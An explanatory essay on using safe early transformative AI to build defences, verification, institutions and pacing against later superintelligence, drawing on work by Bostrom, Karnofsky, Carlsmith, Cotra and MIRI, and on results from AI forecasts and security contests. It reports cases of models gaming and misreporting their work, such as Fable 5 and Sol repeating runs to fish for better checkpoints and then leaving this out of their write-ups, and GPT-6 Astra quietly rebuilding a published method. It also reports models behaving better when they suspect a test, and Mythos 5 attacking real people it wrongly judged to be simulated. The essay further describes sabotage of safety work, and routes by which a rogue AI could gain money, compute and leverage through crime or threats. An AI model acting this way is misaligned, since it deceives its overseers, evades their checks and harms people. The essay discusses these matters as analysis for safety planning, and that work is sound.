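# Protection built with early transformative AI against later superintelligence: defences, verification, institutions and pacing

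## Early transformative AI, superintelligence, and two ways the first can make the second safer

Suppose a company has built an AI that can do the work of a top human expert in most fields of research, and that the AI is safe, meaning it does what its developers and users intend. Nobody has yet built anything far beyond that level, though several groups are trying. The company can run thousands of copies of its AI at once, and its owners, customers and government have to decide what the copies should work on. They could sell the labour to whoever pays most, use it to build a more capable AI, or use some of it to make the world harder to wreck, by repairing insecure software, preparing for engineered diseases, or working out how rival countries might check on one another's AI projects. The case for this last use is that the next, more capable AI may not be safe even if the first one is.

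The company's AI is an early transformative AI, meaning the first AI able to do most research and skilled mental work at about the level of top humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it similarly, as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence might follow soon after early transformative AI, because early transformative AI can do AI research, and each improved AI can then do it faster. This rapid progress is called an intelligence explosion.

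A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) lists misalignment as one of four ways AI can do great harm, alongside misuse by people, honest mistakes and structural risks. Some of the measures below also work against misuse. For example, a well-defended hospital network resists attacks both from a criminal using AI and from an AI acting without human direction.

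By December 2026 AI had reached the level of top experts in some kinds of work but not others. It had solved famous open problems in mathematics and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, but it was weaker at open-ended research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down.

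### Making the successor safe, or making the world safer from it

People could use safe early AI to reduce later danger in two ways. The first is direct alignment transfer, in which safe early AIs make safe successors or check that successors are safe. The second is to use early AI to create protections, which are defences, agreements, institutions and delays that lower later risk. One way to tell the two apart is that a protection would still help if the successor turned out to be misaligned, or if a careless developer elsewhere built it.

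One example of transfer is an AI that examines its successor before release, checking the successor's behaviour and internal workings for signs of hidden aims. If the check finds a fault, the developer can retrain or scrap the successor. The check offers no further protection if it misses the fault, and it doesn't benefit a rival who never runs it.

An AI that finds and patches flaws in a power grid's software provides protection. The patched grid is harder for a thief, a foreign army or a rogue AI (a misaligned AI that acts to gain power or escape human control) to attack, regardless of who trained the attacker. But the patches do not improve any successor AI's aims, and they work only against attackers who cannot find a way around them.

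Automated alignment research during a pause combines protection with transfer. Suppose the leading countries agree to stop training more capable AI for a year, and thousands of AI copies spend that year studying how to give a superintelligence the right aims. The pause is protection and the research is transfer. The research may come too late without the pause, which would only postpone the danger if no research were done during it. The fairest way to divide the credit is to count the extra time as a benefit of protection and whatever the researchers find as a benefit of transfer.

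The distinction matters because the two routes can fail separately. Transfer fails when nobody notices a flaw in the successor's aims, and a protection fails when an attacker can do things its builders did not plan for. A world with both still has a defence if transfer fails. But the routes are not fully independent, because both depend on the early AI being safe. An AI that would approve a bad successor could also leave a vulnerability in the grid's code.

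### Getting the defence before the danger

The idea that one technology can protect against another if it comes first predates current AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) started from the premise that governments can hardly enforce a complete ban on a commercially attractive technology when there are many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defensive systems before many independent powers could acquire offensive ones.

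In that argument, superintelligence is one of the helpful technologies. Bostrom wanted it early because it could advise on policy and shorten the gap between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point regardless. But the argument compares superintelligence only with nanotechnology. If a weaker, safer AI came first, there would be less reason to hurry towards superintelligence, since the weaker AI could supply some of the same advice and defensive engineering sooner and at less risk.

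Twenty years later, Karnofsky's (2022) *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* centred on such an AI. Most writing on AI safety concerned the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that performs as intended. Karnofsky added the "deployment problem" of how and when to build and use powerful AI without knowing exactly how safe it is or how close others are to having their own. The essay follows two imaginary organisations. Magma is a leading AI company. IAIA tracks AI projects and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones, and it could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency.

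The story has three phases. In phase 1, Magma is close to transformative AI but cannot yet trust it, so it works on alignment, guards its models against theft and seeks deals with competitors that would ease the race. In phase 2, Magma has transformative AI that is reliably aligned, but less cautious developers may still release a misaligned one. Phase 3 begins once the risk of such a release is very low worldwide. The main danger then comes from people who misuse AI that follows instructions.

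Protections belong mostly to phase 2. Magma's AIs find and patch security holes and raise the alarm when they detect dangerous AI activity, and IAIA uses them to police agreements. If this isn't enough, IAIA urges governments to clamp down on AI development, by force as a last resort. During this phase, Magma also has to keep making its own AI more capable so that safe systems stay ahead of unsafe ones. It therefore still has to do the alignment work needed to make each new system safe.

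Karnofsky also assumed favourable conditions. Magma has a lead of between six months and two years, and both organisations mean well and trust each other. This is a reasonable way to lay out the options, but it is little help in estimating how often they would be available.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a wider audience of technologists in late 2023 with his essay *My techno-optimism*, and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. Buterin argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't by itself lead to protective technologies. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) points out that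 Buterin leaves open which changes to markets would pay for defence. This matters because a good defence often benefits people who didn't buy it.

Buterin's optimism draws on problems such as smog, acid rain and the damaged ozone layer, where later technology or policy repaired damage done by earlier technology. People had years of visible harm to learn from in each case, but a misaligned superintelligence might not allow a second attempt. Buterin's stress on decentralisation also conflicts with Karnofsky's story, in which an agency strong enough to shut down AI projects provides much of the protection. People who share the aim of building defences first can disagree sharply about whether such an agency is a protection or a threat.

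By March 2025 the question had become a practical one about which uses of AI to speed up. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), identified three clusters. The first helps people see what is coming, with tools such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers. The second helps them agree, by assisting in negotiations or checking compliance with treaties. The third targets particular risks and includes both routes, with automated alignment research listed alongside information security and monitoring for new pathogens.

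They argue for speeding up chosen tools but concede that markets will supply most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. The possible gain may be weeks or months for commercially obvious products, and many months or even years for products that have less commercial appeal or that few people have thought of. But when AI is improving fast, capabilities can advance a lot in a few months, and a small gain can change which of two technologies arrives first. Suppose AI able to design new pathogens will exist by June. A system that screens DNA orders for such pathogens is far more useful if it arrives in April than in August, because an August arrival leaves two months without screening.

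Forethought names several ways to advance protective AI tools. People can collect specialised training data, devise ways of grading performance on the task, and build scaffolding, the software around a model that guides it through a job. They can also persuade companies and governments to reserve compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI) for protective work. Other obstacles have nothing to do with AI, such as clumsy interfaces or customers' distrust, and people can remove those too. Much of this needs nobody else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may well require a consensus. On this basis, Forethought suggests that around 30% of people who work on existential risk should already focus on such tools, and that the share could later pass half.

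Those percentages are judgements without experimental support. The reasoning about order seems sound as far as it goes, but it concerns when a tool becomes available, and a tool protects people only once it is installed. Having a screening system two months earlier helps little if DNA suppliers take three years to adopt it. Forethought includes adoption among the things to work on. It also warns that a small clique could use coordination tools to take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort, or fix humanity's choices before anyone is wise enough to make them.

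### Where the protections do their work

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes a simple model in which every AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" determine whether that happens. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the edge of the range lie, and forecasts where further development will lead. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or stop development before the frontier crosses that edge.

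Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is the flashlight, and capability restraint is the discipline to stand still until the way is clear. All three draw on what the essay calls backdrop capacity, the general health of a civilisation, including its wealth, science, quality of institutions and public discussion, and skill at settling conflicts.

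The four kinds of protection fall into this scheme somewhat unevenly:

| Protection | Where it acts | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Safety progress | An AI has fewer ways to seize power in a hardened world |
| Verification | Capability restraint | Rivals can hold back without relying on each other's word |
| Institutions | Backdrop capacity and risk evaluation | Better forecasts and decisions feed into everything else |
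| Pacing | Capability restraint | Developers wait until the next step is safe |

Patching a power grid counts as safety progress, as research on an AI's motives does, because whether an AI is safe to deploy depends partly on what it could do if it went wrong. The same system might be dangerous if the world's software is insecure but tolerable if that software is secure. Direct alignment transfer also widens the safety range, by improving the AI's motives. Unlike private alignment work, hardening widens the range for every developer at once, including those who take no care.

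The model is crude, as Carlsmith acknowledges. AI capability is not a single quantity, and the factors overlap, since the same research often shows both how to make a system safe and how safe it is. Carlsmith's main interest is automated alignment research rather than protections, and he expects that limiting what AIs can do will not be enough once they are superintelligent, when their motives will also have to be right. Protections would matter most before then, especially in what he calls the sweet spot, where AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written in his own name while he worked at Anthropic, discusses capability restraint at length.

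### Many modest improvements or one pivotal act

Some writers have hoped to go beyond patches and inspections with a pivotal act, a single action, carried out with the help of powerful AI, that drastically improves humanity's position with respect to AI risk. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying he would accept an AI that performed some pivotal feat of engineering if it had a less than fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people. Accepting that risk makes sense only to someone who thinks the alternative is almost certainly worse.

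Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 to the search for a pivotal act. He argued that the risk can fall a great deal without any particular act being pivotal, and that looking for one leads to unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas of what AI labs should do. Carlsmith adds that talk of pivotal acts tends to bring in an unstated assumption that doom is the default.

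Some arithmetic supports Christiano's point. If ten measures each remove a tenth of the risk left by the others, about 35% of the original risk remains (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Together they remove nearly two thirds of the risk, though no single measure removes much. But this calculation holds only if the measures fail independently. If one new ability, such as a talent for manipulating the officials who run the measures, defeats all ten, then they protect no better than a single measure would against an AI with that ability.

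In 2002, Bostrom contrasted ozone-destroying chemicals with nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. A rule against the chemicals still does most of its good if it is sometimes broken, because the harm grows with the number of violations, but a single violation involving the nanobots could end humanity. Modest improvements are a good strategy to the extent that AI risk resembles the chemicals. To the extent that it resembles the nanobots, they are not enough, because someone still has to stop every careless developer.

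## The argument that a safe early period lowers later risk, premise by premise

Modest protections can add up only if people build them, and build them well, before a dangerous AI exists. The hope that a safe early period lowers later risk therefore rests on six premises:

1. There is a usable window, when AI can help a great deal but cannot yet take over.
2. AI is good at protective work by then, and not only at making better AI.
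3. People can trust the work it produces.
4. Enough of the available AI labour goes to protection.
5. People finish the protections in time.
6. The protections still work against AI much stronger than the AI that helped to build them.

The sixth premise is about how protections weaken with age and how a jump in capability affects them. It matters only if the other five premises are true, and none of them is obviously true.

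### A window between useful and uncontrollable

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) calls the safe early period the "sweet spot" and defines it relative to the countermeasures people have taken, so it depends on the world as well as on the AI. A model that could escape a badly secured data centre might be unable to escape a well-secured one, so early protections can give people more time to build the rest.

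The sweet spot is still risky, because AI that can do this much for safety can probably also speed up AI research and so bring the window to an end. Carlsmith calls the range of capability above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI can still do protective work but people are relying on it to choose not to take over.

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether anyone will benefit from the sweet spot. It may not exist, because any AI able to transform safety might already be able to disempower humanity. This could be true if, for example, defending the world's computer networks took the same skills as seizing them. The sweet spot may also be so narrow that AI development passes through it before anyone gets much done. Or it may last long enough, but people may fail to draw out the abilities they need. For instance, a company might have a model capable of excellent vaccine research but not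 know how to get it to do any.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours that the plan makes sense if the window lasts at least six months or a year without a drastic slowdown and people can see it coming. If AI went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence in days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond, and probably nobody would notice until it was too late.

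The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects something closer to that bad case. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. It points to the game of Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days. *The Problem* adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

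Go is a favourable example for this view because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let AlphaGo Zero learn by playing itself. Negotiating a treaty or running a vaccine trial has no comparable setup for self-play. MIRI also expects weaker AIs to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. A safe early period depends on that mixture, since an AI might be very good at finding software flaws and still very bad at running a conspiracy.

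MIRI argues separately that many alignment problems don't appear in AI weak enough to be safe, so people would have to solve them on the "first critical try". This is a bigger problem for direct alignment transfer than for protections, because people can fix a hole in a hospital's software without understanding a superintelligence's motives.

Recent forecasts suggest that the window may open soon. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is about a "superhuman AI researcher", its term for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who made that forecast, also gave a 35% to 65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be about as capable as early transformative AI, or slightly more so.

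In August 2026 the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. METR, which measures what AI models can do, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

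The forecast depends heavily on a single estimate about one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. Their simpler methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman AI researcher, from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecast has also moved so far in three months that it could move back.

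For the protections, though, the pace of progress matters more than the date. Suppose the sweet spot covers eighteen months of progress at the old rate. At double the rate it lasts nine months, and less if AI keeps speeding up its own development. One of the methods in the November update, a toy model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, gives superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra treats twelve months from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI as a plausible default, and would much rather people stretched it to ten years or more. A window probably exists, but without deliberate slowing it could be close to the minimum length the plan requires.

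### The order in which abilities arrive

AI could enter the early period without the skills needed for protective work. Cotra describes an unlucky order of development in which AI becomes extremely good at AI research but at nothing else, not even safety research, which is fairly similar work. People would know that superintelligence was six months away and have thousands of AI workers, but those workers could only help bring it closer.

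Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, objected that an AI this narrow isn't very troubling, because it can't take over or invent weapons. Cotra answered that it could still stumble on a design for an AI that can. The danger would then come at the end of a long period in which the available AIs were useless for defence.

A milder version of the problem already exists. AI learns fastest where success is quick to recognise, such as when a program either runs or crashes. Cotra said that AI helped her friends in machine-learning research much more than it helped her with grant decisions and what she called "weird thinking". She expects AI to lag in negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy, and to be better at writing a convincing plan than at managing the thousands of people and robots who carry it out. In biology, a specialised model that designs viruses could arrive before any model that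 understands medicine and society well enough to plan a response.

AI that is good at AI research is a partial remedy, because it can work on AI's own weak points. A company could, for example, direct it to build a model that is good at biodefence. But this uses up part of the window, and somebody has to decide to do it.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test gives some idea of how well AI could do AI research. The better of two models achieved 15% of the gain from a human invention, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. On a generous assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% once Epoch compared results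 after similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's scope. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Newer models did better, but mostly because the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the top score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye point out that this suggests AI has trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out. Epoch found similar limits in more ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

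These results are weaker evidence against a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 than they seem, because Epoch tested only whether AI could do a whole project alone, and on a single task. AI can also speed up a company's research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the ideas. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

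At the end of 2026, AI did not appear to be gaining abilities in the order Cotra considers unlucky, in which it excels only at AI research. It had solved famous problems in mathematics before it could reliably invent a training method. This is mildly good news for technical protections such as secure software. It is less encouraging for efforts to improve institutions, which depend on the kinds of judgement where Cotra expects AI to lag.

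### Trusting the work

Carlsmith names three core objections to using AI for AI safety: evaluation failures, differential sabotage and dangerous rogue options. All three apply to protections as well as to alignment research.

An evaluation failure occurs when an AI is capable of good work but people cannot tell good work from bad well enough to get it. In a small example from Epoch's test, Fable 5 and Sol repeated nearly identical training runs when they were struggling, so that luck would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left out its own repeats. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person would have to check everything the models reported.

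In differential sabotage, a power-seeking AI would deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks, because it does not want the safety work to succeed. The objection about dangerous rogue options is that an AI with enough ability and access to help in many places may also be able to take over. To repair the control software of a national power grid, for example, an AI needs access to that software. People would need to have aligned such an AI before using it for this work.

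Wiblin suggested that sabotage is mainly a problem when people ask AI to do alignment research, and that other problems might be easier to delegate to it. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a biological weapon has a reason to do biodefence work badly. It also has a reason to sabotage tools that help people reason, because people who think more clearly may realise that it is misaligned. Someone who distrusts the early AI's aims therefore cannot avoid sabotage by giving it defensive work instead.

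Cotra is surely right about the motive for sabotage, but the opportunity varies because sabotage is easier to catch in some protective work than in others. Engineers can test a repaired server by attacking it, and doctors can try a vaccine on volunteers. But much alignment research is about AI that nobody can yet test safely, and bad advice on the terms of a treaty might go unnoticed for years.

If the early AI is safe, sabotage is not a concern, but people still need a way to know that it is safe. According to Cotra, checking everything the AI does slows the work down, while stopping the checks may give the AI the power to take over. If people don't trust a safe AI enough to rely on it, it will produce fewer protections than it could.

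Tests are one way to check how an AI behaves, but models have become better at recognising them. Watching an AI at work is getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people catch misbehaving AI are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

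A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't make the test useless if the model behaves as it would have anyway. But there is evidence that suspicion does change behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's reading of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

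*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. peralice put the model in a situation that tempted it to cheat, then added a line to the prompt explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make cheating easier to miss in testing. If runs are independent, ten of them have a 98% chance of revealing at least one case of cheating when the rate is 34%, but only about a 52% chance when it is 7%.

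It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that is too quick to suspect a test may therefore behave recklessly outside the laboratory even if it behaves well inside it.

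This weakens the evidence from the most relevant tests. UK AISI has simulated the work that models might do inside AI companies to see whether they would sabotage safety research, but a model that recognised the simulation could pass by behaving well only there. So by December 2026, people had better grounds for trusting particular pieces of AI work that they could check than for trusting an AI's general good intentions.

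### A hundred workers out of a hundred thousand

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because AI companies won't put much effort into it, rather than because of sabotage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to have AI take on more of their safety work as it improves. She said none of them had made a quantitative claim about how much of their AI labour this would involve. Once a company has AI that can do the work of 100,000 very able people, perhaps only the equivalent of 100 will work on safety, because competition will press the company to stay ahead.

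A hundred extra workers might outnumber the company's human safety staff. But they would be few compared with the rest of the effort, which would be making AI more capable at enormous speed. Much of the safety work would also be alignment research on the company's own models, leaving even fewer workers to protect the rest of the world.

A company could raise the share of its workers on safety a hundredfold without halting progress. Suppose a company with about 100,000 workers increased its safety staff from 100 to 10,000. That would leave roughly a tenth fewer people on other work. If progress slowed in proportion, the company would lose a little over five weeks in a year. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when the window opens, so a company that made the change alone could lose its entire lead. None would fall behind the others if they all made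 it together.

Wiblin proposed a contract in which each company would devote, say, half its computing power to safety. Cotra thought this contract would raise serious antitrust problems, though a government might be able to help the companies coordinate. A law could require the same share, but somebody would have to define safety research and send auditors who could tell whether a team was doing it. Regulators have few people with that much technical knowledge.

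She put more weight on gradual change. Large companies are bad at sudden reversals, so it would be better if they raised the share of AI labour going to safety steadily, on a schedule, as AI improved. They could also publish how they divide their human staff, AI labour and model training between safety and capabilities, so that outsiders could see, before the window opened, whether a company was keeping to its plan.

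Outside funders could buy AI labour. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and Cotra suggested that much of it might later go to paying for AI, possibly billions of dollars at the critical moment. The price may be high, because a company that can use its chips to build a stronger AI may charge a lot to let anyone else use them. A funder could hedge against this by buying shares in chip makers, or by owning chips and renting them out until it needs them. It would still need permission to run the best models on those chips, and a company with a long lead might refuse to sell access at any price.

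Funders also have reasons to hesitate. A grant at Open Philanthropy could pass through up to four layers of approval, and no one wants to be responsible for spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Still, outside money may matter more for protections than for alignment, because an AI company has some interest in making its own models behave as intended but much less in paying to secure a small town's water supply.

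### Finishing in time

The early period may begin without most people knowing. Cotra worries that a company could see its research speeding up and keep quiet about it. She would like companies to publish their best internal test scores about every three months, whether or not they are releasing a product. She would also like to know how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, because that shows how much of the work people have handed over. Test scores alone won't be enough, since AI can reach the top of today's scales well before it is dangerous. The clearest signal would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but that comes late.

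Once people do know, AI can speed up only the parts of a project it is able to do. For example, a protection might take a year of research and then a year of construction and official approval. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the project still takes more than thirteen months and misses a twelve-month window. Making the research a hundred times faster instead would save only about another month. Starting the construction and approval early would save much more.

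For this reason, Cotra recommends that people specialise now in the work that will be hardest to speed up with AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, which has a long lead time. Software repairs can take effect much faster. A pause during the window would help with whatever takes longest. The fifth premise probably holds for only some protections.

### What the premises are worth together

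A simple formula shows how these doubts combine. Let R be the later risk from superintelligence if people build no protections. Let b be the chance that they do build them, which requires the first five premises to be true. Let h be the chance that the protections hold against much stronger AI, and e the share of the risk that they remove if they hold. The remaining risk is:

R × (1 − b × h × e)

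The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. With R at 30%, b at 0.5, h at 0.4 and e at 0.7, the protections remove 14% of the risk, lowering it only to 25.8%. If b, h and e are all 0.9, the risk falls to about 8%. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. Someone who shares that view could start with R at 90%, which the first set of protections would lower to about 77%.

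Even the modest value of b requires every premise to be likely. For five premises to have a 50% chance of all being true, each must have about an 87% chance, given that the ones before it are true. For b to reach 0.9, each needs about a 98% chance. But multiplying the probabilities in this way can make the plan look worse than it is, because a premise can be partly true. For example, a window too short for building vaccine factories may be long enough for repairing a lot of software.

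The formula can also understate the remaining risk if b is an average over all the ways the future might go. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, with a later risk of 10% if it is slow and 50% if it is fast, so the average is still 30%. Suppose too that people have an 80% chance of building the protections if progress is slow but only a 20% chance if it is fast, so b still averages 0.5. With h and e as before, the remaining risk is about 27.5%, not 25.8%, because people are more likely to build the protections when progress is slow and the risk is already lower.

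Building several protections helps a great deal if they fail independently. The table compares that case with one in which, because of a shared weakness, either all the protections get built and work or none do. Each protection has the same modest values as before.

| Number of protections | Risk if they fail independently | Risk if they all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 24.2% |
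| 10 | 6.6% | 24.0% |

If the protections all fail together, there is an 80% chance that none of them works, so the risk can never fall below 80% of the original 30%, however many more people build. They could share a weakness because the safe early period ends before any of them is ready, or because of the AI that people used to build them. If one misaligned model repairs the power grid, designs the screening of DNA orders and analyses the data from treaty inspections, it can undermine all three. Using models from different companies would help only as far as their faults differ, and Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in other companies' models.

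## Defensive technology: securing software and preparing for biological attack

Secure software was the first protection that people used AI to build in large quantities. It is a form of hardening, which means making computers, public health and other systems more difficult to attack. For example, a company might repair a flaw in its web server or require two people to approve large payments, and a city might prepare for disease by storing good masks or cleaning the air in its schools.

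The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack something compared with protecting it. If a burglar needs $10,000 of equipment to open a $50 lock, the balance favours defence. Buterin's d/acc is largely a proposal to move this balance towards defence. AI could move it either way, because a model that can find a flaw for a program's owner can also find it for an attacker.

### What a rogue AI would have to do without

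More secure web servers should lower the risk from superintelligence because a rogue AI starts out in a weak position, running on computers whose owner can switch it off. To become hard to stop, it needs money, computers that its developer doesn't control, and some way to harm or threaten people. Crime may be the quickest way to get all three. The AI could empty a cryptocurrency exchange, break into data centres and run copies of itself there, or pay a laboratory to make a pathogen without telling it what the order was for.

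With hardening, these crimes take more time and resources and are easier to notice. That helps even if the AI would eventually succeed, because an AI that needs six months and a dozen break-ins gives people more chances to catch it than one that needs a weekend. Hardening may also deter a misaligned AI from trying, since it has more reason to carry on with its job if it expects to fail.

Biological defences work partly by making threats less effective. A rogue AI that still needs people to run power stations and chip factories would hurt itself by killing them, but it could threaten to release a disease unless they obeyed. The threat is weaker against a country that could keep working through an outbreak.

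Hardening leaves many routes open to a rogue AI. The AI could earn money legally by writing software or trading shares, then rent computers like any other customer. It could also persuade or hire people to help it. It may not need to break in anywhere if it already works inside an AI company with access to the company's chips, or if a government has put it in charge of weapons. Hardening therefore helps most against an AI that has to operate illegally, and does little against one that people trust and keep giving more authority.

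### From a flaw to an installed patch

To repair software, someone has to find a flaw, confirm that an attacker could use it, write a patch, test that the patch doesn't break anything else, and install it on every machine that runs the program. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing patches.

The most controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that found and patched flaws in real C and Java programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a paper analysing the contest. The organisers planted flaws in the programs, so they knew how many of these the systems missed.

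The seven teams in the AIxCC final together found 54 planted flaws in 63 challenges and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. By DARPA's published count, that is 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 known flaws, which lowers the final's figures to 77% and 61%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. These results pool the work of all seven teams, so they probably overstate what any one system could do.

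The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java programs. They supplied 11 patches, all for the Java programs. The lack of C patches matters because most operating systems and much other basic software are written in C. After the contest, finalists competed for a further $1.4 million, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in important software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

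In April 2026 Anthropic began a similar effort, Project Glasswing, with a much stronger model. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by finding them.

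Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, had a large backlog of unpatched flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a wider count of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, with 97 confirmed patches (about 6%). Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share patched was bound to rise. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic later said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the repaired software.

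Not everyone trusts these numbers. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. VulnCheck, a security company, checked Anthropic's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies, including reveal dates that did not match when findings had appeared, though it still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. The exact total is uncertain, but the contest, Glasswing and maintainers' complaints all point to the same bottleneck.

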